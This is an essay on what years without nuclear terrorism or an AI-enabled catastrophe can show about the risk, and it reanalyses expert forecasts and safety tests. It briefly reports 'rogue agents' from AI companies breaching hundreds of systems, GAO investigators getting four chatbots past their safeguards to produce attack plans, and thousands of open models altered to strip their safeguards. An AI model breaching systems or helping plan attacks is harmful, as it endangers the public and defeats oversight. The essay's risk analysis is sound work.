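Anyone who distrusts starting odds can set them aside and work out which annual risks the record contradicts. In the 25 years since September 2001 there has been no nuclear terrorist attack. If the annual risk *p* stayed the same, the chance of that was (1 − *p*)^25. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest risk that the record leaves open at the usual standard:

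*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 0.113

Twenty-five years without an attack is compatible with a risk of up to about 11 percent a year, or 70 percent over a decade. The record alone cannot rule out a risk well above the one Allison warned of, or a risk of zero.

This upper limit of 11 percent means that if the risk had been higher, a quiet run this long would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. It does not mean that the risk is probably around 11 percent, or that there is a 95 percent chance that it is lower. Working out how probable each level of risk is would again require starting odds.

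The upper limit on the annual risk falls slowly as quiet years accumulate. Counting from 1992, after the Soviet collapse, gives 35 quiet years and a limit of about 8 percent, still above the 7 percent that Allison's forecast implies. It would take about 300 quiet years to show in this way that the risk is below 1 percent a year.

Even these weak limits hold only if the risk stayed the same. The National Academies say that new policies, new technology, newly discovered weaknesses and shifts in world politics can make old data misleading, and all of these have affected nuclear terrorism since 2001.

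A record of no attacks limits estimates of the total risk over a period but doesn't show when the risk was highest, so it is much less informative about the present if the risk has changed. Suppose the risk was 30 percent a year for the five years after September 2001, while al-Qaeda was still trying to buy a bomb, and 2 percent a year for the next 20. The chance of no attack was then 0.7^5 × 0.98^20, or 11 percent, so the record does not rule out this history. The chance would be the same if the order were reversed, with the 20 safer years first. But if the latest rate continues, next year's risk is 2 percent in the first case and 30 percent in the second.

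The absence of attacks is weakest as evidence about recent changes. Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium in June 2025, about a year and a half ago, and a quiet period that short cannot rule out even an annual risk of 80 percent. Nobody believes the risk is that high, but that is because the uranium would be difficult to steal and turn into a weapon, not because of the record since then.

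Near misses can add to such a thin record. The National Academies advise treating them as data only after checking that they still apply, because whoever suffered the failure may have fixed its cause. Y-12, for example, presumably has a working camera now. The Academies add that the same incident may leave other flaws unnoticed, so fixing one fault does not prove that the rest of the system works.

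### The Lugar survey against the record

In 2024 Baxter and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory reanalysed the Lugar survey of 2005, the best-known set of expert forecasts, to compare its predictions with what happened. They concluded that the experts had been poor predictors, but the study's calculations support a milder conclusion.

In one table, Baxter and colleagues calculate how likely a quiet record would be if each range of the experts' answers were right. If the five-year risk were between 50 and 59 percent, there would be about a 45 percent chance of one quiet five-year period, but only a 4 percent chance of four in a row. If the risk were between zero and 9 percent, the chance of four in a row would be 81 percent. They conclude that, had the experts been good predictors, the vast majority would have given answers below 10 percent.

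That is too strict. By the same table, an expert who answered 15 percent had a 52 percent chance of seeing four quiet periods, so the record gives little reason to call that answer wrong. The experts were also estimating the risk for the five years after the survey, so testing an answer against 20 years assumes that the expert expected the risk to stay the same.

Another table uses the average answers, which put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 29.2 percent. That leaves a 71 percent chance of no attack, but Baxter and colleagues get 75 percent because they treat 0.292 as the expected number of attacks rather than the chance of at least one. They also print 82 percent for both chemical attacks and dirty bombs, although their method gives 74 and 67 percent, respectively. From the five-year estimates, they calculate that the chance of three quiet periods in a row was between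 44 and 61 percent, depending on the weapon, and call this no better than flipping a coin.

A forecast that gives a quiet decade a 71 percent chance has done reasonably well when the decade turns out quiet. Baxter and colleagues also count the experts who answered exactly zero and label those answers correct. Only one of the 79 experts who answered the ten-year nuclear question gave that answer. This measure treats any forecast above zero as wrong if the event doesn't happen, just as it would treat a 20 percent chance of rain as wrong whenever the day stayed dry.

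Taking all four weapons together tests the estimates harder. If the average ten-year estimates were right and the risks were independent, there was about a 20 percent chance that none of the four attacks would happen. A completely quiet decade is therefore some evidence that the experts guessed too high, but it is far from a refutation. If the risks were linked, such a decade was more likely. The experts also greatly overestimated the number of new nuclear states, which is better evidence that they tended to exaggerate in general.

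Baxter and colleagues also applied Bayes' theorem, using the spread of the experts' answers as the starting odds and the absence of attacks as the evidence. This lowered the average estimated probability of a nuclear attack within ten years from 29.2 to 23.2 percent, and within five years from 16.4 to 12.8 percent. They offer this only as an illustration because they consider the survey too flawed to provide good starting odds.

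The estimate falls only because the experts disagreed. A quiet decade rules out the four answers of 100 percent and reduces the weight of the other high ones. If all the experts had been certain that the risk was 29.2 percent, a quiet decade would not have changed the estimate.

### What the survey could not reveal

The survey's weak method is a more serious problem than the experts' score. Lugar and his staff chose experts they knew, so the answers cannot represent the whole field. Almost everyone answered almost every question, although nobody was an expert on all of them, and Baxter and colleagues conclude that many answers came from non-experts. Lugar did not ask the experts to explain their numbers or give a range. The type of weapon and the time period account for only 8 percent of the variation in the answers, and nothing in the published survey explains the other 92 percent.

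Some experts may have answered 50 percent to mean "I don't know". On the ten-year nuclear question, 13 of 79 answers fell between 50 and 59 percent, compared with one between 40 and 49 and one between 60 and 69. If many of those 13 meant "I don't know", the average overstates how worried the experts were.

The published charts group all answers above zero and below 10 percent together, so an expert who thought the risk was one in a million would look the same as one who thought it was 9 percent. The record can't separate these estimates either, so the experts' reasons would have been especially useful.

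Individual answers would also have let analysts check which experts were worth listening to. The National Academies describe a method in which analysts first ask experts questions with known or soon-to-be-known answers, then give more weight to those who do well and often no weight to some of the others. The survey's question about new nuclear states would have suited this method well. But when a University of Washington group asked for the anonymous individual answers in 2005, Lugar's office refused on privacy grounds, according to a document collected by Baxter and colleagues.

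### Chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria

Baxter and colleagues assume in their reanalysis that none of the attacks in the survey took place. They write that none had occurred since 2005, and elsewhere that nearly 20 years had passed without any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear events.

The broader statement is wrong. Islamic State, which controlled large parts of Iraq and Syria, made its own chemical weapons and used them, according to the National Academies. The narrower statement is harder to judge because Lugar asked about a "major" chemical attack by terrorists with "numerous fatalities" without specifying how many deaths that meant. Readers could therefore disagree about whether any Islamic State attack was large enough to count. Chemical attacks by the Syrian government would not count, since the question covered only terrorists.

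If an Islamic State attack counts, the chemical estimates should be revised upward. An expert who had put the ten-year risk at 60 percent would have done better than one who had said 5 percent. The test of all four weapons together would also no longer apply, because the decade would have included an attack.

None of this affects the nuclear record, which nobody disputes. But Islamic State's chemical weapons show that a group with territory and money was willing to make and use unconventional weapons, so scruples alone are unlikely to explain why it had no nuclear bomb.

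### How Lugar's caveats disappeared

Most people who cited the survey left out Lugar's warning that it was not a scientific poll. Baxter and colleagues found 119 documents published between 2005 and mid-2023 that cite the survey, and classed 105 of them as uncritical. That count overstates the problem a little, because 15 of the 105 raised doubts before using the figures. The other 90, about three quarters of the total, praised the survey or cited it without caveat.

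Most documents that gave specific figures also left out the experts' disagreement. Of these 94 documents, 37 cited an average or a median, and only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. A reader who sees only "29 percent" might think the experts agreed, although their answers ranged from zero to 100 percent.

Some writers changed what the survey had asked. The examples collected by Baxter and colleagues include these, all from 2005:

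| Writer | What the writer reported | What the survey said |
|---|---|---|
| Edieal Pinker, in a paper on terror warnings | A 29.2% chance of a nuclear attack on the United States | The attack could be anywhere in the world |
| Charles Digges, for the environmental group Bellona | A 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act, in the headline | 70% was Lugar's total for all four kinds of weapon |
| Sally Chapman, for the Homeland Security Digital Library | A 30 to 40% increase in the likelihood of chemical, biological or radiological attacks | These were the chances of an attack, not increases |

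Such mistakes can distort later judgments of the forecasters. A 70 percent chance of nuclear terrorism would have been a much worse forecast than the experts' actual average, because it implies a 30 percent chance of a quiet decade, while their average implied 71 percent. Shermer's 2016 criticism of the survey rested partly on the same mistake as Pinker's.

The survey influenced government less than its fame suggests. Baxter and colleagues found no official policy document that cited it. Only three federal documents of any kind did: two hearings and a report on a meeting about small boats. Their search covered only public sources, so it would have missed classified papers and private conversations. They suspect that the survey mostly reinforced what people already believed.

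### What risk analysis can offer

If the record can lower only the highest estimates, analysts need another basis for the rest of any estimate. In 2023 the National Academies published a study, requested by Congress, of how well risk analysis can provide one. They concluded that there was little direct evidence for calculating the probability of nuclear terrorism, and they did not estimate the risk themselves.

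Data on whether a group with stolen material could build a bomb, deliver it and make it explode "are simply not available", according to the National Academies, and these are the steps that matter most. Analysts also disagree on whether the risk has been rising or falling. This is a serious obstacle to using the quiet years as evidence, because an analyst who wants to correct for changing conditions must first know which way they changed.

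Analysts often have only expert judgment to rely on, and it has known biases. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each added detail makes the story less likely to come true as told. A vivid account of a nuclear plot can therefore raise an estimate when it should lower it. Splitting a question into parts can also raise the answer. In one experiment described by the National Academies, people's estimate of the share of deaths from unnatural causes was about 70 percent higher when they judged accidents, homicides and other causes separately. Lugar asked about four kinds of attack separately before combining the answers, which may have inflated his total of 70 percent.

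Training only partly corrects overconfidence. In another experiment, people gave ranges they were 98 percent sure contained the right answer. The answer fell outside the range 41 percent of the time, and 23 percent of the time after a round of feedback. Scoring many forecasts does identify people who forecast better than others, including some with no special expertise. But there are almost no events to score forecasts against, and skill at forecasting elections or wars may not carry over to nuclear terrorism.

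The National Academies therefore say that an overall figure for the risk may have "little or no policy relevance". They see more value in narrower questions, such as how likely a certain detector at a border crossing is to detect a given amount of radiation, or which nuclear sites inspectors should visit and how often.

Narrower problems are easier because they can be tested repeatedly. To show that a detector misses a certain source less than 1 percent of the time, a technician can drive the source past it 300 times within a week and check that the alarm always sounds. By the same calculation, showing that the annual risk of nuclear terrorism is below 1 percent would take 300 years without an attack, under unchanging conditions.

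Analysts can also judge whether one site is better protected than another more confidently than they can estimate the chance of theft at either. The National Academies noted that even these comparisons have limits, because thieves may exploit a weakness that nobody considered, one site may be stronger against outsiders and another against insiders, and guards may perform better during an inspection than on an ordinary day.

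The committee is a little too skeptical of an overall figure, because the case for the more expensive measures depends on whether the risk is around 1 percent a decade or, as Mueller argued, far lower. Quiet decades cannot settle that dispute. The most useful evidence would concern the steps of a plot, above all whether a small group with stolen uranium could build a bomb in secret.

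## 2023 to 2026: Reading the absence of an AI-enabled catastrophe

Artificial intelligence may come to affect whether a small group could build a bomb in secret. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites research warning that AI may eventually help would-be nuclear powers overcome bottlenecks in building a weapon. But AI can't supply the uranium, and most warnings about AI and terrorism concern biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

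An AI-enabled catastrophe here means mass casualties, or comparably severe harm, that an attacker could not have caused without AI. This definition excludes harm that AI systems cause without an attacker, a separate danger with incidents already on record. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that "rogue agents" from four AI companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia during 2026.

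### Warnings with a date

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon required expertise that people could not get from textbooks or an internet search. He said AI models could supply only part of that expertise at the time, but he saw a substantial risk that they would supply all of it within two to three years unless developers and governments put suitable safeguards in place.

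That deadline ran out between July 2025 and July 2026. Because Amodei had forecast a capability, the absence of an attack does not prove him wrong. The evidence on the capability is suggestive but not conclusive. Herzog and colleagues cite a 2026 international safety report, which found that several leading companies had restricted their models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, an online forecast, had put the median date for AI helping novices with biological weapons at late 2025.

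Amodei's condition is as hard to judge as Allison's, because nobody defined suitable safeguards beforehand. But Amodei runs Anthropic, which could meet part of the condition itself, while Allison could only urge governments to act. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Herzog and colleagues add that AI companies have often not restricted models that make them money.

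In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the annual chance at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most did not expect models to reach that level before 2030, but testing showed that one had done so by April 2025, before the study came out. No such epidemic has occurred since, which is the likely outcome under either figure. It would take about 57 years without one for the record to become even twice as probable under 0.3 percent as under 1.5 percent.

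In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center, where Allison and Bunn had worked on nuclear terrorism, published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which makes nine predictions about AI. The paper treats a major cyber, biological or chemical attack as if it had already happened and asks which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have led to it. The authors call their predictions falsifiable, but the predictions concern how the first attack will occur. None can be tested until there is an attack, so none can be tested yet, and no number of years without one would count against them.

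Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, told Pazzanese that the group thinks the attack will probably be biological, chemical or cyber, since companies and governments already test for those kinds. The group also thinks it will probably involve either an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, or a closed model with poor safeguards. This second expectation is hard to disprove, because only an attack with a well-protected closed model would contradict it, and after a disaster few people would call the model's protection good.

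| Warning | Event | Deadline | Condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | AI can fill in all the missing steps of a large biological attack | July 2025 to July 2026 | No suitable safeguards | Due; several companies could not rule out such help |
| Williams and colleagues, July 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | None; 1.5% a year | AI matches top virologists on a test | Condition met; no epidemic |
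| Belfer Center, October 2026 | How the first major AI-enabled attack occurs | None | An attack takes place | Not due |

### The record up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no AI-enabled catastrophe is publicly known. In mid-October, Pazzanese described the first big AI-enabled tragedy as still to come. Reports since then have described tests, plots and smaller harms.

The deadliest known case of terrorists using a chatbot is probably the explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025, which killed more than a dozen people. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. This shows that terrorists consult chatbots before real attacks, but not that the cell needed one, since terrorists were building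 car bombs long before chatbots existed.

Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, seems to have gone furthest in using AI. For *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. They told her that the group had begun using AI years earlier, and she concluded that AI had become part of both combat and daily operations. The finding was not new when her article appeared on 2 December. *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026), a September event summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, linked to a *New York Times* report on the subject from July.

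The interviews are good evidence that AI appeals to a large armed group in a poor region, not only to lone attackers in rich countries. They are weaker evidence of how many more people the group has killed because of it. Boko Haram was already one of the deadliest groups in the world, and former members can describe what they used more reliably than what they would have achieved without it. Juelich also co-wrote the Belfer Center's pre-mortem, so the two works are not independent assessments of the danger.

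In one lesser case, Montreal police arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that he may have used AI in the planning, according to *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague. Few details are public, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether AI gave him any useful help.

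Tests have found weak safeguards in AI models. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four systems produced attack plans that GAO considered viable. According to Gliha and Freeman's *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (2026), the plans covered attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism.

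These tests resemble the break-in at Y-12, where activists reached the wall of the uranium store but never tried to get through it. GAO's investigators got past the barrier they were testing but did not go on to buy materials, build anything or hide from the police, so the tests provide little evidence about how many such plans would end in an attack. But if ordinary users can get around the safeguards on four leading systems, those safeguards are unlikely to be the main reason for the lack of large AI-assisted bombings. Safeguards against biological weapons might still work better, since a model's restrictions can vary by subject.

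### Two readings of the 1990s

*The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) compares today's warnings about AI with the 1990s fears of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. Sean Lawson, who studies how people talk about cybersecurity, worked in 1999 on a database of chemical and biological terrorism. He recalls that Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax and failed because such weapons are extremely hard to make and use. By 2001, a decade of warnings about an "electronic Pearl Harbor" had also gone largely unfulfilled. He argues that officials suffered from too much imagination rather than too little, and that their preoccupation with exotic threats distracted them from the growing danger of ordinary Islamist terrorism.

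He was answering people who draw the opposite lesson from September 2001. The House Intelligence Committee had approvingly quoted Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins University professor, who told it that AI was advancing faster than institutions could adapt. Philip Bobbitt, a national security official under President Clinton, wrote in the *New York Times* that America faced two "predictable" kinds of attack: an AI-designed cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and a small group or even one person using AI to create and spread a contagious pathogen. He recalled that he had predicted the September attacks in a 1999 memo.

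The history does not easily support either lesson. The fears Lawson describes concerned the same enemy that attacked, since Osama bin Laden had publicly called in 1998 for acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Bobbitt's memo, if it was as specific as he says, is one success among an unknown number of warnings. He attached no date or probability to his new warnings.

Aum's failure with anthrax is the most useful part of the comparison, but it can support either side. If the sect failed because it lacked technical knowledge, a good AI model might have changed the outcome, and the past record is a poor guide to the future. AI would have helped much less if the sect failed because it lacked the practical laboratory skill, steady supplies and competent management that the work requires.

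### Copies that nobody can lock up

Because bomb material is physical and scarce, governments can guard it, remove it and notice when some is missing. They can't control an open-weight model this way, because anyone can copy it without removing the original and the developer can't recall it. Casper (2025) reported in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that about 7,000 models on a popular download site had been altered expressly to remove their safeguards. Developers can make such changes harder by leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data, but Casper said that current techniques resist at best a couple of hundred steps of retraining. He also said that people who make sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because they can run them offline, where no company can moderate what they do.

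Closed models are more like guarded uranium because the company keeps the model on its own computers, can refuse requests, and can restrict or withdraw access, as Anthropic did in April. But Casper estimated that open models trail closed ones by a few months. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how, in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI with an open-weight model, fell behind when OpenAI and Anthropic released better closed ones, and then nearly caught up with an update. Removing uranium from a site ends the risk there permanently, whereas restricting a closed model keeps the capability from attackers only for a while, which gives defenders time to repair software or prepare other defences.

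Someone with an AI model would still need ingredients, equipment and a person able to work with them to carry out a biological or chemical attack, and governments can guard some of these. Companies that make synthetic DNA, for example, can screen their customers' orders. The ingredients are harder to control than uranium because laboratories and industry use many of them for ordinary purposes. AI could also reduce the skill an attacker needs. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how smaller wars might affect AI dangers, cites a warning from the research organisation CNAS that AI could help non-state groups acquire biological agents faster by troubleshooting failed experiments.

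The comparison with nuclear material fits cyberattacks worst, because an attacker with a capable model needs a computer and an internet connection but no scarce material. If the lack of physical material is what has held terrorists back, a major AI-enabled cyberattack should come before a biological one.

### Organisation and loyalty

Allison concluded in 2018 that the main thing terrorists lacked was the ability to plan and run a large operation. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones*, reports that some analysts still think the jihadist movement is too fractured to mount anything as sophisticated as the September 2001 attacks, but consider new technology an equally serious danger. Broekaret and Clarke argue that tools that make planning easier are especially useful to al-Qaeda and Islamic State, because both are now highly decentralised and rely on followers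 who act alone.

If AI can supply planning skill, it could remove the weakness that best explains the absence of catastrophic attacks, though how far it can do so is uncertain. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, their success rate and their severity. It considers it a realistic possibility that AI-enabled coordination would raise all three, but calls this the most uncertain of the routes it studied.

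Small increases in the number of attempts and in their chance of success can combine to produce a larger increase in risk. Suppose groups make two attempts a year, each with a 1 percent chance of success, so the annual risk is about 2 percent. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, the annual risk rises to nearly 8 percent.

Organisation also requires more than planning, since more than half of Mueller's 20 tasks for a nuclear plot were about secrecy or loyalty. A chatbot cannot make a conspirator loyal, but if one person with AI can do the work of several specialists, the plot has fewer people who might talk. At Mueller's one-in-two chance of success per task, removing five tasks would make a plot 32 times as likely to succeed. Relying on a closed model would reveal the plan to a company that may notice and call the police, a risk the plotter could avoid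 by running an open model at home.

### How little a quiet year excludes

The calculation that gave a limit of 11 percent a year for nuclear terrorism had 25 quiet years to work with. For AI, exposure began only when models became capable enough to make a difference. If that was one year ago, the highest annual risk *p* that the record leaves open at the usual 95 percent confidence is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1) = 0.95

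One year without a catastrophe is therefore compatible with an annual risk of up to 95 percent, and any lower estimate needs other evidence.

The result depends on when exposure began. The next table shows three possible dates. It is based on the assumptions that closed models could first help novices with biological weapons in late 2025 and that open models could do so four months later.

| Start of exposure | Quiet time by December 2026 | Highest annual risk left open |
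|---|---|---|
| First release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 4 years | 53% |
| Closed models able to help novices, December 2025 | 1 year | 95% |
| Open models with the same ability, April 2026 | 8 months | 98.9% |

The last row matters because no company monitors how people use the strongest open models. If capable closed models were available for a year without a catastrophe, that may only be because the companies' monitoring worked, so the year doesn't help estimate the risk once people can run an equally capable model in private.

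A year without a catastrophe under a weak model is also not evidence about the risk from a stronger one that can help with steps the weak one could not. Suppose the annual risk of a catastrophe was 1 percent in 2024, 3 percent in 2025 and 9 percent in 2026. The chance of three years without one was then 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.91, or 87 percent. If the risk had stayed at 1 percent, the chance would have been 97 percent. The record therefore barely favours the constant risk, yet the risk in 2027 would be 1 percent if it is constant and 27 percent if it keeps tripling.

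The restart is only partial, because older evidence still applies to any obstacle that AI leaves unchanged. For instance, if few groups want to start an epidemic that could kill their own supporters, the long history without such an attack remains relevant however capable AI models become.

A sceptic may fairly object that a warning can never be proved wrong if it always refers to the next model, because the waiting period restarts with each release. The objection doesn't apply to a warning about a named capability. An open model released in 2025 will still be available in 2035, so the period of exposure to it keeps growing. If ten years pass without an attack, the record will exclude annual risks above 26 percent from models at that level, provided that defences and the number of willing attackers stay about the same.

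Since the record is so thin, some researchers want to estimate the risk in other ways. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They propose that analysts systematically write and refine catastrophe scenarios, then combine them with quantitative methods. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and suggests the same exercise for severe AI risks.

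Scenarios can reveal dangers that are absent from the historical record, but their vivid detail can also lead people to overestimate the risk, as it can with nuclear plots. To price that risk, an insurer would at least have to commit to a number. But with no past losses to check it against, the number would rest on judgment, as the forecasts of nuclear terrorism did.

### Keeping a record that can teach something

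Much of the argument about nuclear terrorism lasted so long because forecasters had not defined their terms and nobody kept a proper list of attempts. Analysts of AI risk still have time to define their terms and start such a list.

Forecasters should first define what counts as an AI-enabled catastrophe. Casper and his co-authors count a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds that already appear in some AI laws. These thresholds define how large the incident must be, but not how much AI must have contributed. If the New Delhi bomb had killed 60 people, some would have called it the first AI-enabled catastrophe because of the cell's ChatGPT searches, and others would have called it an ordinary car bomb. A panel chosen in advance could judge AI's role by comparing such an attack with what similar groups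 had managed without AI. The panel could also define "poorly safeguarded" before an attack, since everyone will be tempted to apply the term after one.

Analysts need to measure the period of exposure separately for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and for closed and open models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that forecasters tie their assumptions to concrete, observable triggers, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks. A similar trigger could mark the start of each period, such as the first time novices with a given model complete a harmless laboratory task that novices without it cannot.

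Counting attempts is far more informative than counting years without an attack. If investigators knew of 50 serious attempts in one year to use AI for a mass-casualty attack, and all had failed, a success rate above about 6 percent per attempt would be hard to believe (0.94^50 is just under 5 percent). Knowing only that the year passed without such an attack would rule out almost nothing. A useful list would show whether each attempt failed because the model refused, the attackers couldn't obtain materials, the laboratory work failed or someone was arrested. Companies that run closed models can see some of these attempts in their own logs, an advantage that nuclear analysts never had. But Buchanan told Congress that private companies hold the most important data on AI, so governments may need to require reports. Nobody will have such logs for open models, so analysts will depend on police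 investigations there.

A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) urged AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts in them. This could save lives, and tracking conventional attacks would also give an early signal of whether AI makes up for terrorists' lack of skill. If it does, plots with bombs and guns should start to succeed more often among those who use it, well before anyone manages to cause an epidemic. If several years of heavy use pass without such a change, an AI-enabled catastrophe becomes less plausible. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning without transforming terrorism overnight, which would show up as a slow increase in lesser misuse. The signal is imperfect, as it was with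 dirty bombs, because a group set on causing an epidemic may have no interest in bombs.

Companies should also say beforehand what share of serious requests for help with a biological weapon they expect their safeguards to catch. Suppose tests show that a company's safeguards catch 90 percent of them. If the company catches 45 in a year, about five more probably got through, and something other than the safeguards stopped them. If it catches none, there were probably few or no attempts, and it should not claim to have prevented an attack. Without a stated catch rate, the company could credit its safeguards for a quiet year, and its critics could say there had never been a threat. Tests like GAO's can measure the rate if investigators repeat them often and include the most dangerous subjects.

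### Whether missed alarms should count against the next one

The opposing view is that this gives the warnings too much credit. Security experts twice predicted nuclear terrorism within a decade, and no attack came either time. They also warned of terrorist cyberattacks and biological weapons. Lawson sees the AI warnings as repeating this pattern with a new technology. On this view, people should discount them from the start instead of waiting for each one to fail.

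A simple calculation supports some discount. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that experts who call an attack "more likely than not" are accurate, at 51 percent, or exaggerate a true risk of 5 percent. Before any test, the reader should expect an attack with a probability of 28 percent. After two misses, the chance that the experts are accurate falls to

0.49² / (0.49² + 0.95²) = 0.21

A third warning in the same words then justifies an estimate of about 15 percent, roughly half the original figure and less than a third of the experts' estimate.

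How much of this applies to AI depends on why the earlier forecasts were wrong. If analysts tended to treat possible attacks as probable, or officials feared being blamed for ignoring a real threat, the same tendencies may affect warnings about AI. But the failed forecasts are weak evidence about a technology that anyone can download if they failed because uranium is scarce and hard to steal. They also amount to fewer independent tests than they appear to, since every one depended on the same few obstacles.

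Many of the people who warn about AI are also new to the debate, and at least one of their errors was in the opposite direction from the nuclear forecasts. The experts in Williams and colleagues' study expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did. That is a reason to take forecasts of capability more seriously than the nuclear record would suggest. It is only a weak reason to trust forecasts of attacks, which also depend on what terrorists want and can organise. Allison and others misjudged those factors in their earlier predictions.
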